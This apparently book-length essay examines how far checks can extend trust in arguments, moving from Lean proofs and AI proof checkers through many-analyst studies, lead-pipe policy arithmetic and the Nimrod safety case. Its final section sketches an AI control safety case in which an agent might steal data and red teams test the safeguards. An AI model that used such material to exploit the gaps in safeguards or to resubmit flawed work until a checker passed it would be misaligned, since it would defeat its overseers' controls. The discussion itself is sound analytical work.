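A flawed solution can still end with the right answer, as when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) examines this problem in models trained only to get the final answer right, and counts a solution as correct only if every step is. A theorem can also be true when its published proof is wrong. Barkallah and colleagues collected papers that had been corrected. One author reported fixing a lemma and said the main results were unchanged. Another had found a mistake that affected the main result, and no longer knew whether that result was true.

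In Ought's experiment, by contrast, a very weak step was a good sign that the claim was false. Ten of the 49 arguments had a step that scored below 25%, and nine of these were for false claims. The experts had the whole review in front of them and were trying to make the best case they could, so a weak step may mean there was no better argument to find. A gap in a difficult proof is much weaker evidence against the theorem, because good arguments for true theorems can take years to find, as Wiles's did.

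The absence of obvious flaws was less informative. Sixteen of the 25 false claims had no step that scored below 25%.

### How close informal checks can come to Lean

A person or a model can check a short step almost as reliably as the kernel if the step states everything it uses, as a few lines of algebra can. Rewriting an argument as modules produces more of these steps, but it would not have helped much in the case of the high-school activists, because the meaning of "kids" depended on the rest of the review.

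Someone also has to check every step of an argument, unless it would still hold with several errors in it. Models make this practical for many arguments, and an obfuscated argument then fails as soon as the checker reaches the false step and recognises it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short when written in steps an AI can judge, yet too long for even the AI to write out in steps a person can judge.

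Running a checker several times can catch errors that it misses by chance, but not errors that it misses every time. Barkallah and colleagues accept a proof only if every run accepts it. On the 16 research proofs, additional runs raised the share of errors found from 66% to only 71% when proofs were checked in modules, and hardly changed the result when they were checked whole. Using a different model may help more, but all four models failed on 26 proofs, which suggests that this has limits too.

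The mistakes in these tests came from people and models trying to write correct proofs, so the tests provide little evidence about contributors who want to deceive the checker. Such contributors can also keep submitting new versions. If a model accepts a certain kind of flawed proof only 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, somebody who submits 14 versions has a better than even chance that at least one will pass. A sound kernel rejects a false proof every time it is submitted. Organisers who rely on model checkers would have to limit attempts, or have a person read whatever passes, before they could accept informal arguments from strangers.

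## Scientific arguments and policy analyses

A 1983 physics paper on how often high-energy light produces charmed particles has 99 authors and runs to about three and a half pages. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) describes how the work was done, based on one group member's explanation. About 50 physicists collected the data. Five groups in different regions then examined more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to find 47 that showed charm. Many of the authors could not have said how a given number in the paper was obtained. None of them could have revised the theory to fit the result, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

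Hardwig, a philosopher, reduces such cases to a chain of five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that m implies o.
- D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p.
- E knows that D knows p.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for p. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or only the group as a whole knows p. In both cases, E has to rely on the others.

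According to Rolin's *Trust in Science*, Hardwig wrote in 1991 that a colleague's word is good evidence only if the colleague is honest, competent, conscientious and aware of their own limits. Scientists also have selfish reasons to be honest, since fraud can end a career, but Hardwig did not think incentives were enough: "There are no 'people-proof' institutions." The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold adds that peer reviewers do not audit every stage of the research, and that universities and journals seldom punish misconduct effectively.

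Lean comes close to a people-proof institution for proofs, and Hardwig's chain shows how far a blueprint could extend it. In the chain, A reports a measurement m, B reports a measurement n, C contributes the step m → o, and D contributes n ∧ o → p. If C and D write their steps in Lean, E no longer has to trust either of them. But m and n would have to be axioms in Lean. `#print axioms` would list them, so E would at least know exactly which reports the conclusion depends on.

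### A theorem from quantum physics

Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, show that work like C's and D's can be divided in this way. They had AI agents formalise a central theorem about matrix-product states, which describe chains of quantum particles. Each state i of a single particle has a matrix Aⁱ. To find the number that the theory assigns to a whole chain, you multiply its particles' matrices in order and take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

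Different sets of matrices can describe the same chains. Replacing every Aⁱ by XAⁱX⁻¹ leaves the trace unchanged, because each X⁻¹ cancels the X that follows it. The theorem is that two sets of matrices in a certain standard form describe the same chains of every length only if some X turns one set into the other in this way.

The agents worked from a 150-page blueprint and finished the core proof without a `sorry`, in about 62,000 lines of Lean. They proved a special case in an unusual way, using a theorem from pure algebra that was already in Mathlib. Model use for the whole library cost $20,206, and Lu and colleagues estimate that $5,548 of that went to the blueprint's theorem.

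People reviewed the blueprint six times, and the mistakes they found that had wasted the most work were in the statements. The agents had first assumed that the matrices were normalised in two ways at once. Either normalisation is always possible, but most matrices do not allow both together, so the agents had correctly proved a much narrower theorem and built many lemmas on it. In other places they had compared chains in the limit of infinite length, when the theorem required comparing them at every finite length.

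So physicists can divide up a derivation as mathematicians do, with the same need to audit the statements. The proof does not show that any real material behaves like a matrix-product state. That takes measurements, which can be only partly checked by machine. In the charm experiment, 37 of the 47 events passed selection rules meant to remove false signals. A program could confirm that count from the recorded measurements, but not that the detector was working properly or that the rules were good.

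### Twenty-nine analyses of the same red cards

People can disagree in good faith about which rules to choose. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Each team chose its own method, received comments from other teams before anyone had seen the others' results, and could then revise its analysis.

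The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for those with very light skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. None of the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, or other analysts' ratings of their work explained much of the spread.

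The results varied partly because the question was ambiguous. It could refer to the raw difference between two groups of players, or to the difference between players who are alike in every other relevant way. Some teams estimated the first, some the second, and others looked for whatever best predicted red cards. When sociologists later adopted the second meaning and ran 486 versions of the analysis, every odds ratio was above 1, the median was 1.28, and the standard deviation fell from 0.45 to 0.06. A blueprint would have helped because its organisers would have had to state the question precisely before handing it out.

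The answer could still be wrong despite the agreement, because all 486 versions used data that lacked the exact minutes each player spent on the pitch. A modest difference in playing time or style could account for the whole effect.

Researchers can also disagree when the question is precise. In another project, 146 teams of economists estimated how much a US immigration programme had increased full-time work among the people it covered. When the teams chose their own methods, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When the organisers prescribed the research design, that range grew to 4.0 points, partly because some teams did not follow the instructions. It fell to 2.4 points when the teams also received the same cleaned data, though a drop of that size could be due to chance.

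Organisers of studies in which several analysts test the same claim may pick questions that are likely to produce disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by sampling 100 published studies and having at least five analysts recheck one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalysis reached the original conclusion. Claims from experiments held up more often than claims from observational data.

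That is a better record than in the red-card example, but it is still a problem for anyone combining findings. Suppose a policy argument uses five such claims and a new analyst rechecks each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five rechecks reach the original conclusions is about 22%.

In Lean, it does not matter which of two valid proofs a project uses, because both prove the same statement. But two defensible analyses of the same data can give different numbers, so whoever chooses between them influences everything that depends on the result.

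### Choosing an analyst to get an answer

AI makes it easy to produce many analyses and submit the most convenient one. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts almost 5,000 times on three datasets, including the red-card data. They specified exactly which quantity to estimate, but the results still varied widely. On a question about television news and political views, even the sign of the estimated effect varied.

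Some analysts had instructions to be sceptical of the hypothesis, and others to search hard for support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely telling an analyst that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect. A second AI audited every run. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most biased instructions and 23% of the neutral ones, but the instructions still shifted the results among the runs it approved.

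Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 copies of an AI agent the same stock-market data and hypotheses, and these agents also differed substantially in what they chose to measure. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents with different political personas analyse an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already used. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the results of human teams with different ideologies. Prior beliefs seem to matter for some questions, even though they explained little in the red-card study.

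Checking each submitted analysis locally cannot solve this, because the trick lies in choosing which analysis to submit. Organisers can require analysts to register their method before they see the data, much as Prove2Me freezes a statement before anyone proves it. They can also commission many analyses themselves and report the full range of results.

### Replacing one lead pipe

A policy analysis combines findings from several fields, each with choices like these. Take the benefit of replacing the lead pipe that connects a house to the water main. The following calculation is for one infant, and uses published figures with a few round numbers to join them:

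1. Pipes: a plumber confirms that the pipe is lead.
2. Water: the tap water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre, the level above which a 2024 rule of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires water suppliers to act. Anne Sandvig and colleagues estimated in 2008 that these pipes contribute 50% to 75% of the lead at the tap. At 60%, a new pipe reduces the level to 4.
3. Blood lead: an infant whose formula contains half a litre of tap water a day takes in 3 micrograms less. The US Food and Drug Administration assumes that each daily microgram adds 0.16 micrograms of lead per decilitre of a child's blood. The infant's level therefore falls by about 0.5, say from 1.3 to 0.8.
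4. Cognition: Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children in 2005 and found that IQ fell by 2.7 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of blood lead. The gain is 2.7 × ln(1.3/0.8), or about 1.3 points.
5. Earnings: Joel Schwartz and David Salkever estimated in the 1990s that an IQ point adds roughly 1.8% and 2.4% to lifetime earnings. At 2%, the infant will earn 2.6% more.
6. Discounting: suppose the infant would otherwise earn $50,000 a year from age 20 to 64. Economists count later income for less. At a discount rate of 2% a year, these earnings are worth about $1.01 million at birth, so the gain is worth about $26,000.

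The EPA has put the average cost of replacing a pipe at $4,700, and an association of US water utilities puts it above $12,500. By this calculation, the benefit to one child exceeds both estimates. In its far more detailed analysis of the 2024 rule, the EPA estimates annual benefits of $13.5 billion to $25.1 billion and annual costs of $1.5 billion to $2.0 billion.

Different people can check most of this separately, each without reading the other parts, as the author of a lemma can. A chemist can test the water, a toxicologist can review the link between intake and blood lead, and an epidemiologist can rerun the pooled analysis. An economist can do the same for earnings, and anyone with a spreadsheet can check the discounting. But the parts fit together less well than the arithmetic suggests.

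### Where the parts do not fit

The blood-lead factor comes from infants around 1980 whose diets contained roughly 16 or 61 micrograms of lead a day, while the infant in the example takes in 5 micrograms from water before the replacement and 2 afterwards. The next step also extrapolates, because it uses the curve where there is almost no data. About 95% of the children in the pooled analysis had more than 2.4 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, but the average for young American children had fallen to about 0.8 by the 2010s.

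Curves that fit the data reasonably well in the middle diverge at the low end. Kenny Crump and colleagues reanalysed the same children in 2013 and added 1 to each blood level before taking the logarithm. With their curve, the gain is about 0.8 IQ points instead of 1.3. A straight line fitted only to the children with higher exposure would give less than 0.1. An epidemiologist would have been right to approve the original curve for the children in the study.

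Two terms also change meaning between parts of the example. Lanphear and colleagues used the blood lead measured closest to an IQ test taken at about five to ten years old, but the example supplies an infant's level. Salkever's "IQ" came from a US armed forces test for recruits, which was taken by people born around 1960. In both cases, the quantities share a name but measure slightly different things. In a blueprint, this would break the rule that a node must cite exactly the statement that another node proves.

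Contracts like those in software would expose many of these problems. The cognition step could state that it requires a blood lead level between 2.4 and 30, measured in a child aged five to ten. A program would then reject the infant's level of 0.8. To continue, someone would have to add the premise that the curve also holds for infants and at lower levels. There is little direct evidence for that premise, but reviewers could at least see it, as they can see a `sorry` in a Lean proof.

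A mistake shared by several parts of an argument is harder to find. Families with lead pipes are often poorer, and poverty affects both children's test scores and their later earnings. Researchers try to remove poverty's influence from both links, the one from lead to test scores and the one from test scores to earnings. If they fail in the same way at both links and overestimate each effect by 30%, the combined estimate is 69% too large. A specialist who checks only one link cannot discover this.

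A policy analysis can also leave out some effects altogether. When the EPA revised its lead rules in 2021, it put a money value only on children's IQ. Its 2024 analysis added attention disorders, low birth weight and adult deaths from heart disease, which no check of the IQ calculation could have revealed.

An analysis that omits an effect can also do harm. In November 2000 the supplier of Washington, DC's water changed its disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine to reduce harmful by-products. The new chemical disturbed the mineral layer inside the city's lead pipes, and lead in tap water rose far above the permitted level. An analysis of disinfectants could have been correct about by-products and still have led to the switch, because the danger came from the disinfectant's effect on the pipes.

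### The discount rate

The 2% rate in the last step is not a measurement. At 3%, the infant's gain is worth about $18,000, and at 7% about $4,900, less than half the utilities' cost estimate. US government guidance recommended 3% and 7% from 2003. A 2023 revision recommended 2%, but the Trump administration withdrew the revision in 2025.

Economists often break the rate down as

r = δ + ηg

where g is the expected growth of incomes. The number η describes how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer, and δ is a reduction for welfare that comes later, simply because it comes later. Economists can forecast g, though not very reliably. Whether δ should be zero is a question about what people owe to those who will live after them, and economists can't settle it with data. Others prefer to set r from market interest rates, but using those to value a child's future is also a choice.

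Organisers can ask contributors to do the calculation for every discount rate and leave the choice of rate to whoever is accountable for the policy. They cannot accept a stranger's choice of rate on the grounds that it passed a check. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, whose argument Rolin describes, thinks that value judgements like this occur throughout science. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide how much risk of error is tolerable, which depends on how bad the consequences of an error would be. If Wilholt is right, the toxicologist and the epidemiologist have also made value judgements, though less visible ones than the choice of a discount rate.

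### Assurance cases

Engineers already write arguments that combine evidence from many specialists. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some important property, and it is called a safety case when that property is safety. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore installations. Railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft have them too.

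Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, gives an argument a structure that resembles a blueprint. A rectangle contains a claim, such as "the risk of fire in this compartment is acceptable". A parallelogram contains the strategy for dividing it, such as "consider every source of fuel and every source of heat". Further rectangles contain the subclaims, and circles at the bottom refer to evidence such as test results and inspections. Other shapes record assumptions and the system's operating conditions. A small diamond, much like a `sorry`, marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

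Large cases can consist of modules written by different suppliers and joined by contracts. Software can check that every claim has some support and that no reference is missing, but people have to judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether the subclaims establish the claim above them.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the safety case in the *Nimrod Review* (2009) and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

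The most probable cause of the fire was that fuel escaped during refuelling and reached an exposed section of a very hot air pipe. The danger developed in stages. The original design of the late 1960s put a hot pipe close to fuel tanks, a cooling system added around 1979 kept the pipe hot for more of each flight, and a later modification made mid-air refuelling a permanent capability. Engineers could judge each change reasonable for its own purpose, but someone had to consider the pipe and the fuel together. The safety case was supposed to ensure that this happened.

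Haddon-Cave found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its part, more than 40% of the hazards were still open and more than 30% were unclassified, but BAE did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

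Several of these failures would be hard to repeat in Lean, because the kernel checks every line and a project with 40% of its lemmas open does not compile as a finished proof. Better software could therefore have exposed the open hazards, but it would not have helped where the assessors had listed a hazard and wrongly judged it unlikely.

### For and against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe, when they should be trying to show that it is unsafe. The Nimrod assessors are a good example of people who looked for evidence of safety. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, showed that methods for calculating overall confidence in a safety case from its individual claims can give implausible results.

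Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was a bad example of a sound method. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment do more of the work. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby address the concern about bias by giving objections a formal place in the argument. A reviewer can attach a "defeater", a specific reason why a claim might be false, and the authors must answer it or openly accept the remaining risk.

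Rushby has also proposed something close to a blueprint. He wants every reasoning step in a case to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if its subclaims are. A proof assistant could check those steps, leaving doubt only about the evidence and assumptions. But the deduction needs premises such as "these are all the ways a fire could start". Whether such a premise is true is the most difficult question, and no proof checker can answer it. This still seems an improvement, because reviewers know which premise to challenge.

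Both sides argue mostly from case histories. Offshore safety in Britain improved after Piper Alpha, but equipment, training and regulators changed at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the written arguments contributed.

### Safety cases for AI systems

AI researchers have adopted the method for systems that might be dangerous. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. Experts list the ways an attacker might use the model, testers design tasks to represent each one, and the developer shows that the model fails the tasks. A specialist can check any one test, but the conclusion also requires that the list is complete and that a model that fails the tasks could not carry out the real attacks.

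*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Tomek Korbak and colleagues, 2025) goes further and considers a model that might be working against its developer. In its hypothetical example, a company wants to use an AI agent internally and has to argue that the agent will not steal confidential data. A "red team" makes a version of the agent try to steal data in a test environment, while other people operate the safeguards. The case depends on three claims: the red team has brought out the agent's full ability to steal data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the company has extrapolated cautiously from the test to real use.

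This arrangement resembles accepting proofs from strangers in that the company does not assume the agent is honest. But Lean rejects a false proof however clever its author is, while the safeguards have been tested only against the attacks the red team managed to produce. If the agent can do more than the red team got it to do, the estimated risk is too low, even if every recorded test result is correct.
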